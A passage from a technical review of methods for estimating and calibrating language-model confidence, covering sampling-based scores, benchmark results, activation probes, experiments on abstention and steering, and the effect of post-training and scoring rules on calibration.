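Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then used a second prompt to show it the question and answer and ask whether the answer was "True" or "False". The score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "True". They tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, mathematics problems and code. The score worked better in larger models, and it improved when the second prompt also contained other sampled answers. Vashurin and colleagues describe a later version for services that return only text. It repeats the second prompt and counts how often the reply is "True".

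Verbal confidence is simpler still, because the prompt asks the model to state its confidence as a number. Tian and colleagues (2023) devised several ways to ask. The model can give the number in the same reply as the answer or in a second turn, write out its reasoning first, or offer several guesses with a probability for each. It can also choose from a list of phrases such as "likely", and the researcher converts the phrase to a number using a survey of how people interpret such words.

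The confidence scores that models state tend to bunch near the top of the scale. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) found that most scores fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and suggested that models imitate the way people express confidence. Training on human ratings may add to this. Bunching makes a threshold less useful even if the average score matches the model's accuracy. If 80 of 100 answers have a stated confidence of 95%, the system has to report all 80 or none of them.

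### Repeated sampling

A model that has no firm answer will often give different answers when asked again. The simplest score is the share of samples that agree with the reported answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups the samples by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Two answers go in the same group if an entailment model judges that each implies the other. When only the text is available, the probability of a group is its share of the samples:

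$$H = -\sum_{m} p_m \ln p_m.$$

Suppose ten answers to a question fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 by meaning. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum of 2.30 nats.

Suppose all ten answers are the same and wrong. They form one group with a share of 1, so the entropy is 0, the same as for ten identical correct answers. Any threshold on this score that withholds the error also withholds every correct answer that the model gives all ten times. Drawing more samples won't help if the model keeps repeating the mistake.

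Farquhar and colleagues state in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) that their method targets errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, not false claims that a model learned from its training text. They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning.

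Results also depend on the sampling settings. Temperature is a number that divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates the samples on the most likely tokens. If a question has two possible one-token answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, ten samples all give the first answer about 3% of the time. At a temperature of 0.3, the first answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all ten samples give it about 56% of the time. Semantic entropy is therefore zero far more often at the lower temperature, even though the model's knowledge is the same.

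Later methods replace the hard groups with degrees of similarity. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2024) fill a K × K table S with the similarity of every pair of K answers. Their degree score is the average dissimilarity,

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij},$$

and it requires only text. If similarity is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, the degree score is the chance that two answers drawn at random, with replacement, disagree.

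| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy | Number of groups | Degree score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 3 | 0.34 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.54 |

Counting groups gives the first and last of the three-group cases the same score, although the samples agree much more in one of them. A related method, EigV, uses the eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the table. Its score equals the number of groups when they are perfectly separate and varies smoothly when they overlap. SAR, which Duan and colleagues published in 2024, combines similarity with token probabilities. It gives more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning and treats a sample as more probable if other probable samples resemble it.

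Sampling is harder to apply to long answers. Vashurin and colleagues leave it out of their tests on single claims because the other samples may not mention the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto count how many further answers contain a claim, so their method treats a claim as doubtful when the other answers merely omit it. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in biographies written by GPT-4 by turning each claim into questions and sampling answers to those, but this multiplies the computation required.

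### Ensembles and outside evidence

Sampling repeats one model's answer, whereas an ensemble compares several models. The ensemble's prediction is the average of its members' predictions, and a Bayesian method similarly averages over the sets of weights θ that are plausible given the training data. Liang and colleagues give the standard division of the resulting uncertainty:

$$H[y \mid x] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[H[y \mid x,\theta]\bigr] + I[y;\theta \mid x].$$

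The first term is the average uncertainty within each model, and the second is the disagreement between models. If two models are each certain of a different answer, their averaged prediction is an even split with an entropy of 0.69, all of which comes from disagreement. If both models give each answer a probability of one half, the total is again 0.69, but the disagreement is zero. In principle, comparing the two terms distinguishes missing knowledge from questions with several good answers, which a single model's samples can't do.

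The obstacle to using deep ensembles is the compute needed to train every member from scratch. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) describes versions that need less compute because they keep one large model fixed and either train several small sets of additional weights or estimate a distribution over one such set. These versions still require access to the model's weights and further training. Members that share a base model can also share its errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models.

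Retrieved documents can expose an error that a model repeats every time. The system searches for text about a claim and uses an entailment model to check whether the text supports it. The score can be the highest probability of support from any retrieved passage. An article that gives 1964 would contradict the false claim that the Golden Gate's span was the world's longest until 1981, but an article that mentions only the bridge's length would neither support nor contradict it. In that case, the score depends as much on the search as on the claim, and Vashurin and colleagues object that knowledge sources are generally incomplete. A wrong or outdated article can also support a false claim.

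### LM-Polygraph's results

Vashurin and colleagues measure ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, or PRR. They discard answers in order of uncertainty and track the average quality of those that remain. With A for the area under that curve,

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{method}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}},$$

so 0 is no better than discarding at random, and 1 is the ideal order. These are some of their results for Mistral 7B on conversational questions (CoQA), trivia (TriviaQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8k):

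| Method | CoQA | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8k | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Token entropy | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Degree score | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| SAR | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
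| P(True) | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.00 | −0.03 |

Sequence probability requires no extra computation and ties for the best average in the table. It does as well with the other model, Stable LM 2 12B, where it averages 0.43, the same as claim-conditioned probability and higher than SAR at 0.41. The sampling methods do best on trivia and conversation but fall behind on multiple choice, where the answer is a single letter and the samples can't vary much.

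P(True) is close to random for both models. Vashurin and colleagues suggest that the models are too small to judge their own answers, which fits Kadavath and colleagues' finding that the method improves with model size. Results for verbal confidence are consistent with this. With GPT-4o-mini, the best verbal method reached a PRR of 0.44 on the exam questions, against at most 0.32 for sampling methods. On trivia, the best sampling methods did better, with 0.60 against 0.55 for the best verbal method. The results show no single best wording for verbal confidence prompts. Asking for several guesses instead of one raised the trivia score from 0.42 to 0.52 when the model gave its confidence in the same reply, but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.48 when the confidence came in a second turn.

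The benchmark recommends token probabilities for short answers and sampling for long ones. The results grouped by answer length seem to support this strongly. For answers of one or two characters, sequence probability has a PRR of 0.71 and the degree score has 0.64. For answers of 139 to 210 characters, sequence probability falls to 0.38 and the degree score rises to 0.78.

The 0.78 calls for caution because the degree score never exceeds 0.41 on any single task with long answers (mathematics, translation or summarization). The pooled figure is probably higher because each length group mixes tasks whose outputs differ greatly in quality. Translations average above 0.8 on the benchmark's measure of agreement with the reference text, while summaries average below 0.1, so a score can do well just by separating summaries from translations. On GSM8k, where the answers are long, sequence probability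 beats the degree score with both models.

To compare methods on single claims, Vashurin and colleagues generated biographies of 100 people in four languages and used GPT-4 to label the claims. Claim-conditioned probability had the best AUROC in English, Arabic and Russian, between 0.67 and 0.74. In Chinese it tied with P(True) at 0.61, while sequence probability was no better than chance. Some of the team helped create claim-conditioned probability, but its lead is consistent. The practical benefit is modest, because an AUROC of 0.74 is close to the one in Yona and colleagues' simulation, where a strict threshold discarded about half of the correct answers.

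### Results from 2026

Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming, using DeepSeek-V3 and small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models (1 to 4 billion parameters). They tested 16 of them on answers without written reasoning. Among those 16, the degree score and EigV had the best average rank over seven measures for the small models, followed by sequence probability.

That average combines ranking with calibration. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, the degree score and semantic entropy have the same AUROC, 0.70, but their calibration errors are 50 and 66 percentage points. On that test, the degree score's advantage comes from the scale of its numbers, which a designer can change with a few labelled answers. BSDetector, which combines agreement among samples with the model's own assessment, had the best AUROC, 0.72. On the programming problems, perplexity reached 0.64 and the degree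 score 0.55, though with only 164 problems each figure is uncertain by about 0.04. On mathematics the model got almost everything wrong, so the AUROCs are little help in judging any method.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Its method samples ten answers and uses a sentence encoder to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning. It groups the answers by the similarity of these lists, lets each answer belong partly to several groups, and computes an entropy u between 0 and 1. If the largest group looks fragile, for example because it is small or loosely packed, the method raises u by multiplying the odds u/(1 − u) by a factor between 1 and 2.

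With Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the method had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for token entropy, 0.70 for P(True) and 0.73 for an earlier form of semantic entropy. It also scored highest on the other four question sets. Its lead was smaller against stronger methods on Llama-3-8B, at 0.87 to 0.85. The full procedure took 6.4 times as long as generating a single answer, mostly because of the sampling.

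An AUROC of 0.88 would make thresholds far more useful, but there are two reasons for caution. Karimi and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its embedding, the list of numbers an encoder produces for it, was close enough to that of a reference answer. The score depends on the same kind of embedding, so the encoder's mistakes can affect the score and the labels together. The adjustment also can't help when the model repeats the same error. If all ten answers fall into one group, u is 0, so the odds are also 0 and multiplying them changes nothing.

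In the paper's example, nine answers name Sydney as Australia's capital, one names Canberra, and u is 0.55. Under the printed formulas, u would be that low only if the two groups' embeddings pointed in nearly opposite directions. It would be about 0.95 if they were at right angles, and higher still if they were more alike. Such a score would mostly show whether the ten answers split at all. The abstract also claims a limit on the error rate among accepted answers, but the theorem guarantees only that the system accepts at least a chosen share of the correct ones.

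Across these studies, sequence probability is hard to beat on short answers, and asking small models to assess their own answers works poorly. Token entropy and semantic entropy rank less consistently. Token entropy was ahead on TriviaQA in LM-Polygraph, about level in Ou and colleagues' test of Qwen3-1.7B, and well behind in Karimi and colleagues' tests, but the prompts, model versions and marking all differed. Kang and colleagues' 2025 comparison also had no consistent winner. None of the comparisons covers a current frontier model, and very few include ensembles or retrieval, so a company choosing a method today would have to run its own comparison.

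### How marking can distort a comparison

Researchers have to decide which answers are correct before they can grade a confidence score. Liang and colleagues note that papers do this differently, often without stating how, yet report their results side by side. One common choice is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. A sentence that matches the reference except for an added "not" still scores high. Researchers then pick a cut-off above which an answer counts as correct, and Vashurin and colleagues call the usual cut-offs arbitrary.

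The choice of quality measure can change which method performs best. For summaries by Stable LM, one variant of a score based on token probabilities had by far the best prediction rejection ratio (PRR), 0.61, when quality was measured with ROUGE-L. The same score had a PRR of 0.04 when quality was measured with a model that compares meanings.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al., 2025) identified answer length as a systematic cause of such distortions. Sequence probability falls as answers get longer, and some correctness measures make more mistakes on longer answers. If the reference answer is "1937", the reply "1937" gets a ROUGE-L score of 1, but "It opened in 1937" gets 0.4 because three of its four words are not in the reference. With a cut-off of 0.5, the second reply counts as wrong.

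Suppose a model gives 100 correct replies, half of them single words and half full sentences, and the marking scheme wrongly counts the 50 sentences as errors. If every sentence has a lower probability than every single word, sequence probability gets a perfect AUROC for detecting errors that don't exist. A score that ignored length would get about 0.5 on the same replies and look useless. Santilli and colleagues compared seven correctness measures and found that language models acting as graders were among the least affected by length, although these graders also make mistakes.

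### Rescaling the scores

A designer who has labelled answers can correct the scale of a score after the fact. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended for image and text classifiers, fits a single number T. Applied to a confidence score s, it gives

$$s' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it changes neither the AUROC nor the combinations of answer rate and error rate that a system can reach.

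Using a single temperature for all scores also limits how much calibration can improve. The invented scorer B from the first section gave scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.80 to claims that were correct 90%, 60% and 35% of the time. With T = 2.09, the scores become 0.90, 0.74 and 0.66, and the expected calibration error falls from 0.225 to about 0.10. No temperature can bring the lowest group to 0.35, because temperature scaling cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it.

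Applying the temperature to a full set of options, instead of to one score, can change the order of confidences across questions. Suppose a model gives 0.77 to its preferred answer on one question and about 0.046 to each of five others, and on a second question gives 0.5 to each of two answers. At a temperature of 2, the first confidence drops to 0.45 and the second stays at 0.5. Such changes can improve or worsen the ranking, and the procedure for fitting T does not optimize the ranking.

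Isotonic regression is more flexible. It finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises, merging neighbouring groups whenever a higher score goes with lower accuracy. For example, if four equally large groups with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have accuracies of 50%, 80%, 60% and 90%, it merges the middle two and assigns them 0.7, their combined accuracy. Scorer B needs no merging, so it gets the same result as with histogram binning. Merging creates ties, which can change the AUROC slightly, but the method never ranks a lower-scored claim above a higher-scored one.

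Vashurin and colleagues used a version that avoids ties, which improved calibration for almost every method and left nearly all the rankings unchanged. Histogram binning calibrated about as well, but it could reorder the answers. With binning, the PRR of P(True) rose by 0.78, while that of the number of meaning groups fell by 0.38. Binning can reverse a score that ranks worse answers above better ones, as P(True) often did with these small models. Some of that gain may come from pooling the tasks, since a bin that contains mostly summaries gets a low value even if the score is unrelated to the quality of each summary.

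## Experiments on confidence signals inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can check them for signs of error instead of relying on the model's outputs. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to predict whether the model's answer is correct. To collect the training data, a researcher asks the model many questions with known answers, saves the activations at one layer and one token for each question, and labels each of the model's answers right or wrong.

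A linear probe multiplies each saved number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) writes the estimated chance of a wrong answer as

$$\hat p(\text{wrong}) = \sigma(w^\top h), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where h is the list of activations and w the list of weights. If h were (0.5, −1.2, 2.0) and w were (1.0, 0.5, −0.4), the total would be 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.9, and the chance of an error would be 0.29. Real lists contain thousands of numbers. The probe can read them after the model has answered or at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

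### What probes cost and what they add

Running a probe takes almost no computation. A list of activations in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so the probe needs about 4,096 multiplications, while the model needs about seven billion to produce one token.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy, the spread of meanings among repeated answers. For each training question, they saved the activations from one answer, sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They divided the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a linear probe to predict a question's group from the saved activations. Training doesn't require labeling answers as right or wrong. After training, the method requires only one answer per new question, whereas repeated sampling takes 5 to 10 times as much computation.

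Sampling fewer answers reduces the probe's compute advantage. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that needs 41% fewer samples on average for the same performance, or about six answers instead of ten. That still takes several times as much compute as a probe. But even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

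Probes are well suited to long answers because they can score each part as the model writes it. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses them to flag made-up entities, like people's names. It also tests asking the model about its own errors as an alternative. For two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, this gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, much worse than on short trivia answers. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) scores individual tokens with small neural networks instead of linear probes, and reports better detection than earlier methods on long factual answers, health questions and trivia.

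A probe can have a high AUROC and still add little to the signals available from a model's outputs. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the available output signals into one strong baseline and then added activations. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. An operator with a good output-based score for open-ended questions would therefore gain almost no accuracy from a probe, but one with a weak score could gain more.

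### Carrying a probe over to new topics

A probe can learn cues that work only on its training questions. If a model gets most sports questions wrong, a probe can do well by detecting that a question is about sport, but that won't help it find errors in medical answers.

Kossen and colleagues tested semantic entropy probes on trivia, questions about Wikipedia passages, biomedical questions and questions people had typed into Google. On tasks outside the training set, the probes did better than probes trained to predict correctness, but worse than sampling methods that use about ten times as much computation. They suggest that semantic entropy is easier to find in activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on facts outside it.

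Even a probe that still ranks answers well on a new topic may need a new threshold, chosen on labelled answers from that topic.

### The implicit threshold

A probe can detect a signal that the model never uses. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use confidence when they decide whether to answer. Their Google DeepMind study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and covers GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model.

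Kumaran and colleagues turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. Another model wrote the wrong options, some of which are easy to rule out. For example, "Golden Gate" is an option in a question about who received a scientific award in 2010.

The models first answered without an option to abstain. The main confidence measure was the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling on another 1,000 questions. In a separate prompt, each model rated its answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models then received the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option. This prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

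Kumaran and colleagues modelled the chance of abstaining as

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C C + \beta_D D),$$

where C is the confidence from the run without the fifth option and D is the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right. The chance is one half when the sum in brackets is zero, so the implicit threshold is

$$C^* = -\frac{\beta_0 + \beta_D D}{\beta_C}.$$

For Qwen, the fit gave β₀ = 3.017, β_C = −4.510 and β_D = 0.041. At the average D of 0.646, the threshold is (3.017 + 0.041 × 0.646)/4.510, or about 67%.

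The table gives the results for all four models. Accuracy when answering comes from the counts of right and wrong answers. The estimate for abstained questions assumes that each model got the same number of its answered questions right in the run without the fifth option as in the run with it.

| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Estimated accuracy on abstained questions | Implicit threshold |
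|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 60% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 50% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 82% | 77% | 66% | 74% |
| Qwen | 66% | 44% | 71% | 59% | 67% |

The implicit threshold is the midpoint of a gradual change. GPT-4o's chance of abstaining falls from 80% to 20% as its confidence rises by about 55 percentage points. The 77% figure also depends on the choice of fit, because the threshold is 56% (2.746/4.871) using the published coefficients for confidence alone.

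Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or the ease of finding related text on Wikipedia, with a standardised effect about ten times as large as any of theirs. But confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of only 0.11, where 0 means no better than knowing the overall abstention rate and 1 means a perfect prediction.

Abstaining also removed fewer errors than one might expect from the thresholds. GPT-4o abstained on more than half of the questions. It would have answered about 60% of those correctly, and 31% of the answers it did give were wrong. A sharp 77% threshold on well-calibrated confidence would have kept the error rate below 23%.

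Kumaran and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of questions, too few to analyse. The consistent result across four models is therefore weak evidence about models that nearly always answer.

### Steering the signal

To test whether confidence affects abstention rather than only correlating with it, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They selected 25 correctly answered questions on which the model strongly favoured its answer over abstaining, and 25 on which it favoured its answer only slightly. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a steering vector, which they added to or subtracted from the activations at the last token of the prompt while the model worked on 500 other questions.

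Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7%. The steered figures are averages over steering at each of layers 30 to 40, in the middle of the network.

Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to divide the effect of steering between two routes. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, in which steering moves probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in policy, meaning how often the model abstains at a given level of confidence. Some of the effect fits neither route, and the parts don't add up to exactly 100% because the statistical model is nonlinear.

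The 67% figure partly follows from the confidence measure, which is the probability of the best real answer minus the probability of the fifth option, abstention. The analysis tracks how far steering moves this difference. The model always picks the option with the highest probability, so it answers when the difference is positive and abstains when it is negative. The measure is therefore very close to the decision it is meant to explain, and the steering vector came from the same difference. The experiment shows that the direction controls abstention, but it can't cleanly separate the model's estimate of being right from an inclination to choose the fifth option.

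Steering changed Gemma's accuracy much less than its answer rate. Under the strongest steering toward low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest steering toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right.

### Instructed thresholds

In the last phase, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether models follow a confidence threshold, T, given in the prompt. They told each model to silently rate the chance that its answer was correct, from 0 to 100, and to answer only if the rating exceeded T. They varied T in steps of ten.

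They again fitted a logistic model, this time with T as one of the inputs. Leaving difficulty aside, the instructed threshold at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain is

$$T^* = a + k\,C,$$

with C in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a = 0 and k = 1, so at 80% confidence it would switch from answering to abstaining when T passed 80. It would also switch abruptly.

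| Model | k | a | T* at 80% confidence | Rise in T that takes abstention from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46 | 86 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54 | 46 points |
| DeepSeek | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76 | 109 points |
| Qwen | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67 | 81 points |

All four models abstained more as the instructed threshold T rose, but none followed the instruction closely. When GPT-4o is 80% confident and the threshold is 50, it should answer, but the fit predicts that it would abstain slightly more than half the time. At 50% confidence, the fit predicts that it would abstain more than half the time even with a threshold of 0.

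DeepSeek looks closest to the ideal, with k near 1 and a near 0, but its abstention rate rises so gradually with the threshold that moving the threshold from 0 to 100 would not raise the rate from 20% to 80%. Its T* of 76 also does not account for difficulty, which has a sizeable effect. If that fit used raw difficulty scores, as the earlier one did, T* for a question of average difficulty would be about 96.

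Raising the confidence threshold in the instructions improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slowly, by about 1.1 percentage points on the questions it answered for every ten-point rise. GPT-4o was 64% accurate when it had no option to abstain, so at this rate it would reach about 74% at a threshold of 90, an error rate of 26%. If its answers really had more than a 90% chance of being correct, the error rate would be below 10%.

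The wording of the instruction also mattered. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100. Gemma's results therefore reflect a favourable prompt, and an operator who writes a single instruction may get much less compliance.

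The multiple-choice format limits how far these results apply to ordinary use. The listed options narrow the possible answers, and a random guess is right a quarter of the time. The models had to reply with one option and no written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't cover uncertainty that arises while a model works through a problem. In an open-ended answer, no single token represents the model's confidence.

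### Commitment and correctness

The ten-step ratings helped predict abstention in all four models, even after the analysis accounted for token probabilities. They were much worse than token probabilities at identifying errors, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.63 to 0.75. A model's stated confidence may therefore be a better guide to whether it will abstain than to whether its answer is right.

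In June, Kumaran (2026) tested this directly in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. A model answers a question, then states its confidence in response to a separate prompt that doesn't mention abstaining. Later, it sees its answer again and chooses whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The same researcher led both studies, so the June paper extends the earlier work but isn't an independent check of it.

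The non-reasoning models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B. They answered the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and harder, ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro. The reasoning models were Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B in thinking mode. They also answered hard graduate-level questions and open questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which partly addresses the limits of the earlier format.

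The main measure is the gap between how well confidence predicts the later decision and how well it predicts correctness:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}.$$

The average gap for stated confidence was +0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, while the gap for token probabilities was close to zero. The stated-confidence gap was similar in size in reasoning and non-reasoning models, and it persisted when Kumaran removed the advice to be careful from the abstention prompt.

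Stated confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its rating is below 60%, the rating predicts abstention perfectly, even if it predicts correctness badly. To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the non-reasoning models, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from any estimate of correctness.

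That conclusion holds only if the noise affects just the stated rating. If the noise also affects the decision to answer, the remainder will still predict abstention and not correctness, as it did in the test. For example, a model that overestimates its knowledge of chemistry could state high confidence in its chemistry answers and give them instead of abstaining, whether they are right or wrong. The test shows that stated confidence and commitment share an influence unrelated to correctness, but not whether that influence is a separate readiness to commit or a faulty estimate behind both. In either case, someone setting a threshold faces the same problem, because a high rating can accompany a firm but wrong answer.

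Kumaran used probes to find a similar difference inside Gemma 4. On activations recorded immediately after each answer, before the model had seen the abstention prompt, a probe trained to predict whether the model would abstain reached an AUROC of 0.94, while one trained to predict whether the answer was correct reached 0.66. At the end of the question stem, before the answer options, the figures were only 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal about the decision appeared after that point. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, so moving the activations along one barely changes the other probe's score.

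To test whether confidence signals affect abstention, Kumaran built one steering vector from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low token probabilities. Because the vectors partly overlapped, Kumaran used only the part of the stated-confidence vector perpendicular to the other. Steering toward low confidence with this part made Gemma 4 abstain more often on 200 other questions. Steering toward high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with. Steering with the part specific to token probabilities also changed how often the model abstained, so neither signal alone determines the decision.

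A model's decision to abstain contains some information about its errors. Under the standard prompt, models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in all 24 model and question-set combinations, by 3 to 26 percentage points. The steering results are good evidence that models act on internal confidence signals, and the fitted curves are consistent with a gradual threshold. But no experiment in either study shows that a given signal strength corresponds to a fixed error rate. An operator can establish that correspondence by counting errors on labelled answers, or a developer can try to train it into the model.

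## Training experiments on calibrated confidence

Developers pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it to be an assistant, using example answers, human ratings and rewards for correct solutions. OpenAI observed in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that post-training worsened calibration on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this happens even when accuracy improves.

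Studies of newer models find similar damage to calibration. Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, by reinforcement learning. A program gives each final answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this training raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and a measure of its overconfidence from 0.31 to 0.36, so most of the overconfidence existed beforehand. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 21% for GPT-4o and reduces it to 7% by aligning GPT-4o's confidence with that of a small pre-trained model.

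Reinforcement learning doesn't always make calibration worse. In *Know When You're Wrong*, another round of reinforcement learning lowered average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.163 to 0.135, because accuracy rose closer to confidence, which was already too high. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate chosen answers, lowered ECE to 0.034.

Post-training can also change when confidence is informative. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems in three ways: reinforcement learning, imitation of a stronger model's correct solutions, and distillation, in which the stronger model supplies a target for each token of the trained model's own attempts. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were.

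Before the reinforcement-trained copy had written anything, this confidence predicted whether it would solve a problem with an average AUROC of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the starting model. An AUROC below 0.5 means that confidence tended to be higher on problems the copy failed to solve. Reversing the ranking would give 0.68, slightly above the distilled copy's 0.64, the best score. Once the solutions were complete, the reinforcement-trained copy had the most useful confidence. A vote among its most confident 10% of solutions was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a vote among all of them. The same filter lowered accuracy for the other two copies. Two of the four test sets have only 30 problems each, so the averages are rough.

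### Proper scoring rules

A reward for correctness alone does not encourage a model to state its confidence accurately. A developer can also score the stated confidence, but this requires a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is correct.

Some natural scores fail this test. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, and the penalty is the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 0.6 costs 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48 on average, while stating 1 costs only 0.4, so this penalty would teach the model to exaggerate. With the squared distance, which is the Brier score, stating 0.6 costs 0.24 and stating 1 still costs 0.4. For a true probability p and a stated confidence q, the expected Brier score is

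$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when q = p.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a correct answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Pre-training applies a logarithmic score to every token, which may be why pre-trained models tend to be well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B. The pre-trained and supervised fine-tuned versions, both trained with proper scores, were better calibrated than the version further trained on preferences with a score that isn't proper. This fits the explanation, but the comparison covers only one model family, and the preference-trained version also had an extra stage of training.

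### A reward for correctness and calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the two aims in a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. With c = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q-c)^2.$$

A correct answer stated with confidence 0.9 earns 0.99, a wrong one stated with 0.9 earns −0.81, and a wrong one stated with 0.1 earns −0.01. The expected reward is

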